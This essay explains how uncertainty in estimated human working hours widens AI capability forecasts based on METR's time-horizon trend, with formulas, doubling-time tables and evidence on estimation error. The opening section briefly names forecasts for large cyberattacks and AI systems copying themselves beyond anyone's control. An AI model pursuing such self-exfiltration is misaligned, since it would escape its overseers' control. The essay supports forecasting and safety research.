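# How order-of-magnitude uncertainty in task hours widens forecast dates

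## How estimated working hours turn into a forecast date

Some forecasters predict when AI will be able to do a job by estimating how many working hours a skilled person would need for it. They compare this estimate with the length of task that current AI systems can complete, and assume that this length will keep doubling at its recent pace. The forecast date is when the length reaches the estimated hours. Forecasters have used this method for large cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and AI systems that copy themselves onto computers outside anyone's control.

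The hours are usually a judgement, because nobody has timed a professional carrying out a catastrophe from start to finish. An estimate that reflects this uncertainty often spans a factor of ten or more. At the growth rates that researchers published in 2025 and 2026, a factor of ten in the hours moves the forecast date by between ten months and two years. A shift of that size matters a great deal to a claim about next year but little to one about the next decade.

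### The time horizon

These forecasts use a measure from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. A 16-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a person two eight-hour working days. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI system runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of its measurements, notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete correctly.

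To measure it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so. One of the longer tasks, making a Python tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes eight hours. They hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They set each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or to a researcher's estimate where no timing existed. They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and scored every run as a success or a failure.

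For each model they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, which is why *h* is called the 50% horizon. Because the curve uses logarithms, the predicted success rate depends on the ratio of *t* to *h*. Going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task therefore lowers the model's odds of success by the same factor as going from eight hours to sixteen.

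Kwa and colleagues next plotted the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. A straight line fits the points in between well, which on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon's doubling time is constant.

This line is tempting to extend because its vertical axis is marked in hours, and anyone can place a real job on it. A benchmark score, by contrast, stops at 100% and gives little information about the world outside the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues extended the line to 167 hours, a month of work, and the newsletter Understanding AI used it to give a 2028 date for month-long tasks. Once somebody has estimated the hours a cyberattack would take, they can use the same line to get a date for the attack.

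Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes and follows the logarithm closely elsewhere, so the tenfold step from three minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. For a forecast that starts at many hours, it helps that the logarithmic scale looks sound for the longer tasks in the suite. But GPT-4o, a model from 2024, still had a horizon of only about six minutes, so the models behind the recent trend crossed much of the easy range, and a doubling time fitted to them may overstate the pace of future progress. METR also had no task longer than 30 hours in the suite it used in early 2026, so there are no data to support the trend line above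 that length.

### From hours to a date

Write *h₀* for the starting horizon, *D* for the doubling time and *H* for the required hours, the task length that an AI system must manage before the scenario becomes possible. After a time *T* the horizon has grown to *h₀* × 2^(*T*/*D*). Setting this equal to *H* and solving for *T* gives the conversion:

$$\text{date} = \text{starting date} + D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h_0}\right)$$

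The logarithm gives the number of doublings still to come, and the doubling time *D* is how long each one takes. If the estimate of *H* is ten times too low, the correct date is later than the forecast by *D* × log₂(10), or about 3.32 doubling times. This delay does not depend on *H* or *h₀*, so it is the same for a task estimated at 100 hours as for one estimated at 100,000.

The last value to choose is *D*, and published estimates of it differ by more than a factor of two. Kwa and colleagues found 207 days, or roughly seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-tested 14 models. The doubling time was then 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days (interval 107 to 161) for models since 2023, and 88.6 days for models since 2024. Many accounts, including Newsroom America's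 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), use a round figure of four months.

The shift in the date for each of these values is our calculation:

| Doubling time | Models behind it | Hours uncertain tenfold | Hours uncertain a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024, enlarged suite | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 4 months | round figure in wide use | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
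| 131 days | since 2023, enlarged suite | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 196.5 days | since 2019, both suites joined | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025, first suite | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

One order of magnitude of uncertainty in the hours spreads the forecast date over ten months to two years. A wider spread requires either several orders of magnitude of uncertainty or a slow trend. For uncertain hours alone to spread a forecast over five years, they would have to span a factor of about 380 at seven months per doubling, or about 33,000 at four months (our calculation). When a forecaster gives a range of a decade or more, hardly any of it can come from uncertainty about the hours, unless the forecaster has no idea how large the task is.

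Kwa and colleagues wrote that even if their absolute measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to AI agents that handle days or weeks of software work. In an appendix, they compared how errors in the starting horizon and in the doubling time change the forecast date for a one-month horizon, starting from the model o1's horizon of 39 minutes. Halving the starting horizon delays the date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

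In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, a task estimated at 100 to 1,000 hours is between 2.6 and 6.0 doublings away. We calculate that the forecast date falls between early 2027 and March 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, and between about August 2027 and May 2029 if it doubles every 196.5 days. The uncertainty in the hours accounts for 13 months at the faster pace and 21 at the slower. Switching from the faster pace to the slower one moves the early date by six or seven months and the late date by more than a year, so for a 1,000-hour task the choice of pace matters as much as the tenfold uncertainty in hours.

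The starting point of 16 hours calls for caution because METR states on its tracker that measurements above that length are unreliable with the task suite it then had. The figure is also becoming dated, since METR published its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The update adds tasks far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America, which cited an article in MIT Technology Review.

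A newer starting point moves the forecast only as far as it departs from the assumed trend. A model on the four-month line would have reached roughly 65 hours by that day, and one on the 196.5-day line roughly 40. Restarting from either number at that line's doubling time gives the dates above. Naam's November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, inferred it from an index of benchmark scores, so it can't replace a measurement on timed tasks. If we accept it and start from 35 hours in November 2026, the forecast is May 2027 to mid-2028 at four months per doubling, and September 2027 to June 2029 at 196.5 days (our calculation). The early ends move by one to three months, but the gap between the ends stays at 3.32 doubling times.

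### When the doubling time is uncertain too

No forecaster knows which trend is right, though this section has so far treated each one as if it were known to be. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it changed the tasks, a drop METR attributes largely to a slightly different mix of difficulty. In March 2026, METR made a correction that cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less, which would lengthen the January doubling times somewhat.

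Other evidence conflicts on whether growth is faster or slower than the trend. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of seven months would shorten to 3.7 months (our calculation). Naam argues that growth is slower, based on figures OpenAI released about its own staff's use of AI. In those figures, the length of real research tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend line, if extended, would predict.

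A forecaster who takes this seriously has two uncertain quantities to multiply, the doubling time *D* and the number of doublings *N*. If they are independent, the variance of the product is

$$\mathrm{Var}(DN) = \bar D^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N) + \bar N^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D) + \mathrm{Var}(D)\,\mathrm{Var}(N)$$

where the bars denote averages. The first term carries the uncertainty in the hours and the second carries the uncertainty in the trend. The third is usually small. What matters is that the second term contains the square of the number of doublings. An error in the doubling time repeats itself at every doubling, while an error in the hours enters once.

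Suppose the doubling time is 5 months with a standard deviation of 1 month. Suppose also that the forecaster gives the hours an 80% chance of lying within a tenfold range, and that the errors follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the hours follows a bell curve. Ten times is 3.32 doublings, and the middle 80% of a bell curve is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation of *N* is 1.30 doublings. The results, again our calculation and again from 16 hours in March 2026, depend heavily on how far away the task is:

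| | 100 to 1,000 hours | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of doublings | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Average date | around the turn of 2027–28 | autumn 2030 |
| Variance from the hours (months squared) | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Variance from the trend | 18.5 | 119.9 |
| Variance from both together | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Standard deviation of the date | 7.9 months | 12.8 months |
| Share due to the hours | about two thirds | about a quarter |

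Uncertainty in the hours contributes the same 42.0 in both columns. Better hour estimates are the best way to narrow the forecast date for the nearer task, but they hardly help for a task of several work-years or more, where a better estimate of the trend is more useful. With these inputs, the hours and the trend contribute equally for a task of about 1,400 hours, or roughly eight or nine months of work.

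That crossing point assumes a standard deviation of one month for the doubling time, which is somewhat narrow. It gives an 80% interval of 3.7 to 6.3 months, while published values run from under three months to seven. With a standard deviation of 1.5 months, the hours contribute just under half of the variance in the forecast date, even for the 100-to-1,000-hour task. Uncertainty in the hours matters most for tasks only a few doublings away and steadily less for more distant ones.

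All of this assumes that growth stays exponential. If each doubling comes faster than the last, as some forecasters expect, each extra order of magnitude in task hours adds less time to the forecast than the one before.

### Averages of hours and averages of dates

Forecasters often have several estimates of the working hours and want one date. They can average the hours and convert the result to a date, or convert each estimate and average the dates. Averaging the hours first always gives the later date.

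If one expert estimates 100 hours for a task and another estimates 10,000, their average is 5,050 hours, which at four months per doubling gives a date 33 months after the starting date. Converting each estimate separately gives 10.6 and 37.2 months, which average 24 months. The two methods differ by nine months (our calculation) because the date depends on the logarithm of the hours, which grows more slowly as the hours increase. The larger estimate therefore dominates when the hours are averaged, but both estimates count equally when the dates are averaged. With estimates of 100 and 1,000 hours, the difference shrinks to three months.

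The same thing happens within a single distribution. If the hours are lognormal with a tenfold 80% interval, their arithmetic mean is 1.5 times their median, which adds 0.58 of a doubling. With a hundredfold interval, the mean is five times the median, which adds 2.3 doublings, or nine months if the doubling time is four months and fifteen months if it is 196.5 days (our calculation). A forecaster who converts the expected number of hours into a date therefore pushes the date back unintentionally. Converting the geometric mean avoids this because it gives the same answer as averaging the dates.

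METR uses the geometric mean when it combines several people's times for one task. A lead researcher on the time-horizon paper later estimated, in a note for METR, that using the arithmetic mean instead would raise the averages by about 25%.

### Errors that act like errors in hours

The conversion formula uses the task hours *H* only in the ratio *H*/*h₀*, where *h₀* is the starting horizon. Halving *h₀* therefore has the same effect on the forecast date as doubling *H*, so uncertainty about *h₀* widens the range of dates in the same way as uncertainty about *H*.

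Uncertainty in a model's time horizon can shift a forecast date by most of a year. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5. At four months per doubling, a forecaster who starts from 55 hours expects 100-hour tasks around the end of June 2026, and one who starts from 8.5 expects them in May 2027 (our calculation). The interval for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, was a little narrower, at 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. An older measurement put the same model at 4 hours 49 minutes, and the lead researcher wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

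Choices in the analysis add to the uncertainty. When METR left the publicly available tasks out of its suite, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. As Kwa and colleagues had explained, an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models together, so the trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope.

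Some of these errors cancel. If METR's contractors are slow, its horizons are too long. But if a forecaster estimates the required hours for equally slow workers, that estimate is too high by the same factor, and the ratio is still right. The ratio is wrong when the required hours and the horizon refer to different kinds of workers. METR times capable professionals who are new to the task, so a forecaster who estimates the hours an attack would take a veteran team and divides by METR's horizon will get a date that is too early.

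The required success rate works the same way. METR's fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate *p*:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80% success the bracket is one quarter, and how much this shortens the horizon depends on the slope *β*. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, with almost the same doubling time (204 days against 207). Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore delays the forecast date by a fixed 2 to 2.6 doublings. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.6, where METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes against 12 hours at 50% (our calculation), a factor of about ten. Part of this gap is an artefact of the curve fitting. METR reports that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and that using other reasonable curves raises the 80% horizon of recent models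 by up to 100%.

The right reliability standard depends on the scenario. An attacker who can try again after a failure may accept a 50% success rate, or much less. A plan that collapses at the first detected mistake needs far more than 80%, a level that current measurements can't reliably cover. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, the formula gives a 98% horizon about 90 times shorter than the 50% one (our calculation), a difference of nearly two orders of magnitude. That estimate is too uncertain to rely on. According to the lead researcher's note, measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and METR's whole suite has 228.

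The gaps are widest when the task in the scenario is unlike the tasks in the suite. The same note gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work in which an AI system must operate a computer by sight. Naam compares benchmark-based estimates with what Google and OpenAI report from their own offices. At 80% success, he puts the length of real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI (after an adjustment of his own), 41 and 33 times shorter than the benchmarks suggest. He also concedes that under exponential growth, even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings.

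Our calculation puts these on one scale:

| Source of the discrepancy | Factor | Doublings | At 4 months | At 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic instead of geometric mean of human times | 1.25 | 0.3 | 1 month | 2 months |
| Public tasks left out (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3 months | 5 months |
| Systematic error in human times, one direction | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 80% instead of 50% success | 4 to 6 | 2.0 to 2.6 | 8 to 10 months | 13 to 17 months |
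| Interval for Claude Mythos Preview, end to end | 6.5 | 2.7 | 11 months | 17 months |
| Real tasks at Google and OpenAI instead of benchmarks | 33 to 41 | 5.0 to 5.4 | 20 to 21 months | 33 to 35 months |
| Operating a computer by sight instead of software work | 40 to 100 | 5.3 to 6.6 | 21 to 27 months | 34 to 43 months |

To combine independent errors, we square their standard deviations, add the squares and take the square root. If the interval for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is a 95% interval, as METR's usually are, its standard deviation is about 0.7 of a doubling. Combining this with the 1.30 doublings from a tenfold range of hours gives 1.47. By our calculation, that is as much uncertainty as a forecaster would have if they knew the starting horizon exactly but had a 13- or 14-fold range of hours.

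The last two rows do not belong in that sum because they are shifts in a known direction. A forecaster who knows that the scenario needs such work should correct for them before drawing any range. The correction is reliable only if both kinds of work improve at the same pace. Naam's more serious objection is that they do not, and if he is right, the error grows with every doubling instead of staying fixed.

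### Three questions for a forecast

With the arithmetic settled, what separates one published forecast from another is how its author treats the hours, and three questions bring that out.

A paper may give the hours as a single figure, a range, a bound or a word. A single figure, such as 1,000 hours, gives a single date and doesn't show how uncertain the author was. A bound limits the date on only one side, so "at least 1,000 hours" gives an earliest date but no latest one. "Months" of work could mean two work-months or eleven, roughly 330 to 1,800 hours, and that range alone spreads the forecast date over about ten months at the four-month pace (our calculation).

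An author can state a range of hours but convert only its midpoint into a date. The interval around that date may still look plausible because it includes uncertainty about the trend, but it leaves out uncertainty about the hours. For a task estimated at 100 to 1,000 hours, that omission would remove about two thirds of the variance.

The headline claim, which is the sentence other people quote, can leave out the uncertainty. In the example above, 100 to 1,000 hours at four months per doubling gave early 2027 to March 2028. Summarizing that result as "2027" keeps the middle of the date range but omits the tenfold uncertainty in task hours.

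## How far estimated hours depart from measured ones

A forecaster who estimates that a task will take 100 to 1,000 hours claims to know its length within a factor of ten. Hardly anyone has checked such claims, because a check requires one person to write down an estimate and another to do the work while being timed. In the few checks that exist, which cover jobs lasting from minutes to a few days, professionals' estimates for clearly specified tasks are usually within a factor of two or three of the measured time. The error can reach a factor of ten or more when nobody has decided who will do the work or what kind of work it is.

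### Estimates for well-specified tasks

The closest comparison comes from finance. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) contains 25 tasks, each requiring a complete spreadsheet model of a company, built from its public filings. A finance professional with an investment banking background, who had helped design the tasks and their grading scheme, estimated that each would take 8 to 16 hours, with an average of 12.5. Other finance professionals then built ten of the models, taking 6.5 to 35 hours, with an average of 18.3.

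| Type of model | Estimated hours | Hours taken on the two timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Merger of two companies | 12 to 16 | 17 and 20 |
| Three linked financial statements | 13 to 16 | 35 and 35 |
| Leveraged buyout (a purchase funded largely by debt) | 11 to 15 | 19 and 21 |
| Lender's view of a borrower | 10 to 12 | 6.5 and 7.5 |
| Valuation from future cash flows | 8 to 10 | 11 and 11 |

None of the ten measured times falls inside the estimated range for its type (our comparison). Eight are above it and two below. The ranges were narrow, with the top never more than 1.4 times the bottom. To include eight of the ten measured times, each range would have had to run from about 0.6 to 1.7 times its midpoint, making the top nearly three times the bottom (our calculation). Krumdick and colleagues attach no probability to the ranges, so the estimator may have meant them as typical values rather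 than limits.

The estimator had pictured someone working smoothly through a familiar routine. The analysts who did the work had two to five years' experience, had never seen the tasks, and had to follow somebody else's grading scheme, which added steps to their usual way of working. They also gave up their usual plug-ins so that they would have the same tools as the AI systems in the study. Some tasks required a slide presentation as well as the spreadsheet. The two times that came in under the estimate were shorter because the analysts had already practised on the buyout models before building the lender models, which reuse much of the same logic.

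Even with firsthand knowledge of the tasks and written instructions for each, the estimator was off by as much as a factor of 2.4, enough to move a forecast by about five months if the time horizon doubles every four months. The direction of the error also varies. For APEX-Agents, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, a third of them in finance, Krumdick and colleagues list an average estimate of 1.8 hours and an average recorded time of 1.4 hours.

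Software developers forecast their own hours well on typical jobs but badly on the longest ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tabulates data from a METR study in which 16 experienced developers forecast how long they would need for 246 issues (bugs and requested changes) in software they maintained. The median forecast was 1.5 hours and the median time taken was 1.2. At the 90th percentile, the forecast was 4.0 hours and the time taken was 3.8. But the longest forecast was six hours, while the longest issue took ten. Issues of more than four hours made up 9% of the forecast hours and 32% of the hours worked.

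Those figures compare two distributions, so they don't show how far off each forecast was, and the errors on single issues may well have been larger. The developers also reported their own times and could use AI tools on about half of the issues. The pattern still matters for estimating large projects, because the developers expected their tasks to be more alike than they were, and a few overruns took up a third of the total time.

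### The same task for two different people

A much larger gap opens when the estimate and the measurement refer to different workers. Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared the time that the maintainers, the staff who look after the code, had spent on them with the time that outside contractors needed. Only four issues have a time for both groups:

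| Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.6 |

Kwa and colleagues summarize this as a slowdown of 5 to 18 times. If anything, these ratios are too low, because two of the contractors' fixes did not get full marks, and one of those needed changes before the maintainers could have accepted it.

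Both sets of times are correct. The first issue takes five minutes for someone who knows the code and 81 minutes for a capable programmer who has to find out how the project works. The contractors lost time on questions such as what a particular tool was for. The number of hours a task takes is therefore not a single figure unless we specify who is doing it.

The contractors' times, not the maintainers', match METR's horizon and fit the AI models' results on these issues. One issue, which asked for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes, but the models failed at it in all of about 30 attempts. If a veteran estimates 100 hours for an attack and the same slowdown applies, a newcomer would need 500 to 1,800 hours. At four months per doubling, the forecast date would then be nine to 17 months later (our calculation).

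The slowdown is probably smaller for long tasks, because part of it is a fixed amount of time spent getting started. An extra hour makes a five-minute fix take many times longer but adds little to a month-long job. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 timed attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

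A check on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, supports this. Annotators had sorted the issues by how long they thought an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would need. Four issues that they put at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two that they put at one to four hours took between two and three hours, as predicted. But large projects require more background knowledge than small fixes, and new employees often need weeks before they contribute much. The ratio for a task of several hundred hours is probably below 18, but nobody has measured it.

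An error that shrinks as tasks get longer also distorts the measured doubling time. When Kwa and colleagues used the annotators' times for SWE-bench Verified, the horizon appeared to double about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' errors may explain the difference. If the easiest issues take longer than their labels, the weaker models that could solve only those issues had longer horizons than the labels imply, and growth since then has been slower than it appeared. A forecaster who used the 70-day figure would spread a tenfold range of hours over less than eight months, instead of almost 16 (our calculation).

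### Few long tasks have a measured length

The time horizon is partly based on estimates. METR's January 2026 suite has 162 tasks besides its very short ones, and Tadepalli found that 96 of them have lengths based on people's timed attempts. For the other 66, the task's creator or an author who knows the task well estimated the length. In the suite METR used a year earlier, Kwa and colleagues relied on estimates for only 21 tasks.

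Half of the timed tasks take less than about 25 minutes, three quarters take less than 1.3 hours, and only 15 take more than four hours. Of the 31 tasks that METR rates at eight hours or more, five have a measured length, and no measured length exceeds 18.5 hours. Other collections include longer tasks, but their lengths were not measured. GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, includes a task listed at 605 hours, a figure that the task's writer supplied and reviewers checked.

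This affects the starting horizon of 16 hours, because METR's task lengths in that range are mostly estimates. The people who made those estimates had designed the tasks, as had the estimator in the finance study. If they also underestimated the hours by an average factor of about 1.5, METR's long tasks are harder than their labels indicate, and the best models are about two months further along the trend than METR's figure implies (our calculation, assuming the horizon doubles every four months). The error would cancel if the person estimating the hours in the scenario were equally optimistic.

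Timed lengths also have weaknesses. METR bases them only on successful attempts, and often fewer than half of the attempts at its longer tasks succeeded. The contractors could earn a bonus for finishing fastest, and the payment scheme also gave them a reason to abandon a task early. Although METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task, Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for them, using the same method as for AI models. They consider this figure artificially low because people gave up for reasons, such as boredom, that don't apply to a model.

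It is hard to say how long a task takes when most professionals fail at it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) adjusts for failures by dividing the human time by the success rate, where that rate is available. For one set of tasks on which people succeeded 72% of the time, this adds about 40% to every length. For a task that 40% of people complete, it would multiply the length by 2.5 (our calculation). Two reasonable definitions of a task's length can therefore differ by as much as an estimate differs from a measurement.

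### Inferring human time from AI results

If timing people is too expensive, it may be possible to work out how long a task takes from how AI models perform on it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried this with a method from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. The probability that model *j* succeeds on task *i* is

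$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

where *σ* is the S-shaped curve used for the time horizon, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Human times play no part in this step. Liu and colleagues then took the 170 tasks in METR's first suite and fitted a straight line between each task's difficulty and the logarithm of its human time:

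$$\log(\text{human time}) = \text{slope} \times b + \text{intercept}$$

The line accounts for 81% of the variance, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26. The line gives an estimated human time for any task that a range of models has attempted.

Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles from four competitions, with records of how long the first people to solve each puzzle took. They found that 92.3% of the predictions fell between half and double the recorded time. The method did less well at explaining which puzzles took longer, accounting for 45% of the variance. They also asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate the times from the task descriptions. Both overestimated the Cybench times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were too close together, much like the forecasts of METR's developers.

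These estimates are off by up to a factor of two either way, which is about as accurate as the finance professional's, and they cost far less to obtain. But Liu and colleagues had to leave out every Cybench puzzle that no model had solved, because the results look the same whether a task is slightly too hard for every model or far too hard. The tasks in catastrophe scenarios are of this kind, since forecasting a date for them assumes that no model can do them yet. The method can therefore improve estimates of the lengths of tasks near the current horizon, but not estimates of the hours required for catastrophe.

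Liu and colleagues find that the horizon doubles about every six months and treat this as independent support for METR's trend. Their evidence on which models solve which tasks comes from several benchmarks, but they convert difficulty to hours using only METR's human times. If those times are too low for the longest tasks, the inferred times are too low as well.

### Hours of one kind of work, a horizon for another

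So far the estimate and the horizon have both concerned the same kind of work, but horizons differ between kinds of work. To compare domains, METR estimated how long people need for the tasks in nine existing benchmarks, then calculated which horizon would produce each model's published scores. For science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, which means operating a computer by sight, were 40 to 100 times shorter, as mentioned earlier. They grew at a similar rate but lagged by about two years.

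Those levels are out of date, but the gap between them shows how much the wrong horizon can distort a forecast date. A 100-hour job of that kind is as far in the future as a software job of 4,000 to 10,000 hours. A forecaster who timed the job perfectly but used the software horizon would therefore be as wrong about the date as one who used the right horizon but underestimated the hours 40- to 100-fold.

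The size of the gap is uncertain. METR describes each benchmark's result as fairly noisy, and many of the human times behind the comparison are rough. For example, a METR researcher timed himself on one set of mathematics problems. The evidence on visual computer use comes mainly from one benchmark, OSWorld, whose creators traced three quarters of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A weakness that specific could disappear quickly, which would shrink the gap much faster than a steady trend implies. However, METR points out that models did almost as badly on a benchmark of web tasks where they could read the page's structure as text.

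In some domains the growth rate differs too. METR estimated that the distance Tesla's self-driving software covers without a failure was growing by only 0.6 doublings a year. At that pace, a tenfold error in the hours would move a date by about five and a half years instead of one (our calculation). For some tasks, length is only weakly related to difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. No horizon usefully describes results like these, so even a perfect estimate of the hours would not give a date.

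METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also notes that the benchmarks leave out most of the work in some large, well-paid occupations, such as management and nursing.

### How wide a range of hours should be

Scenario tasks have little in common with the finance models. Someone estimating how long it would take to plan and carry out a major cyberattack has no written instructions or grading scheme. People rarely specify whether the hours are for a veteran team or competent newcomers. The work may involve programming, unfamiliar software, and people trying to stop it. METR's tasks have no opponents, and very few penalize a single mistake.

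By our rough calculation, the range of estimated hours widens quickly as sources of uncertainty combine. Suppose a well-specified task deserves an 80% interval spanning a factor of 2.8 (1.5 doublings), the width that would have covered eight of the ten finance tasks. If the forecaster also doesn't know whether the hours are a maintainer's or a contractor's, we add METR's average slowdown factor of about 12 (3.6 doublings). Combined as independent errors, the two come to 3.9 doublings, or a factor of 15. If it is also unclear whether the work is closer to software or to visual computer use, adding a further factor of 40 in the same way widens the range to about a hundredfold.

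This calculation treats each gap as an 80% interval of a bell curve and rests on ten finance tasks, four software issues and a noisy comparison of benchmarks, so the exact factors are unreliable. But the order-of-magnitude uncertainty comes almost entirely from questions the forecaster left open, rather than from misjudging how long a specified task takes a specified person.

The forecaster can remove the largest part of the fifteenfold range without timing anyone, by stating that the hours are for a skilled professional new to the task, the kind of person METR times. That leaves a factor of about three for a job of a few days. No evidence supports a range that narrow for a job of several hundred hours, since the longest timed task in METR's suite took less than 19 hours and the developers' worst errors were on their longest issues. A tenfold range is a reasonable default for jobs that long,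 and it should be wider if the kind of work is in doubt.

Splitting a long job into steps and estimating each one helps somewhat, because some of the errors cancel. The ten finance tasks each took between 0.6 and 2.4 times the middle of their estimated ranges, but together they took 183 hours against an expected 123, a factor of only 1.5 (our calculation). The estimated total was still too low because the estimator was generally optimistic, and such a sum also omits any step the estimator didn't think of.

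## Forecasts for a task of fixed length: a week, a month, a year

Some forecasters avoid estimating hours by picking a round length, such as a month of work, and predicting when AI systems will manage tasks that long. The hours are not in dispute, because the forecaster chose them. The uncertainty returns if a reader takes the date as the answer to a different question, such as when AI will be able to do research or cause a catastrophe, or if the forecaster gives the length as a word like "weeks" and leaves readers to supply the number.

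### METR's one-month forecast

Kwa and colleagues extended METR's trend line to 167 hours, which is one month of work in a 2,000-hour work-year. They counted working hours because people can't work around the clock. A calendar month has about 730 hours. With METR's doubling time of 207 days, a reader who mistakenly used that figure would get a date more than a year later (our calculation).

The paper's central estimate is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Its introduction gives the interval as mid-2028 to mid-2031, but its discussion gives mid-2028 to mid-2030, which matches the stated width.

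To see how much the date depends on their data, they changed one ingredient at random, worked out the trend again and noted when the new line reached 167 hours. They repeated this 10,000 times for each ingredient:

| Ingredient | What they changed | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Drew a new sample from the existing tasks | Whether other tasks would give another date |
| Runs | Drew a new sample of the models' attempts | Luck in single attempts |
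| Models | Drew a new sample of the models | The small number of models behind the line |
| Method | Varied the weight of similar tasks and a setting in the curve fitting | METR's own choices of analysis |
| Human times | Multiplied each task's length by a random factor, based on how much people's times vary | Noise in the timing |

Each ingredient therefore produced 10,000 dates, which Kwa and colleagues drew as a box with whiskers. The box runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the dates, and the whiskers extend to the 10th and 90th percentiles.

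The changes to the human times test uncertainty only in the hours of the tasks METR used to measure the models. Each task gets its own random factor, so lengths that come out too long offset lengths that come out too short. An error shared by all the tasks, like the one considered in the LessWrong reanalysis, would not cancel out.

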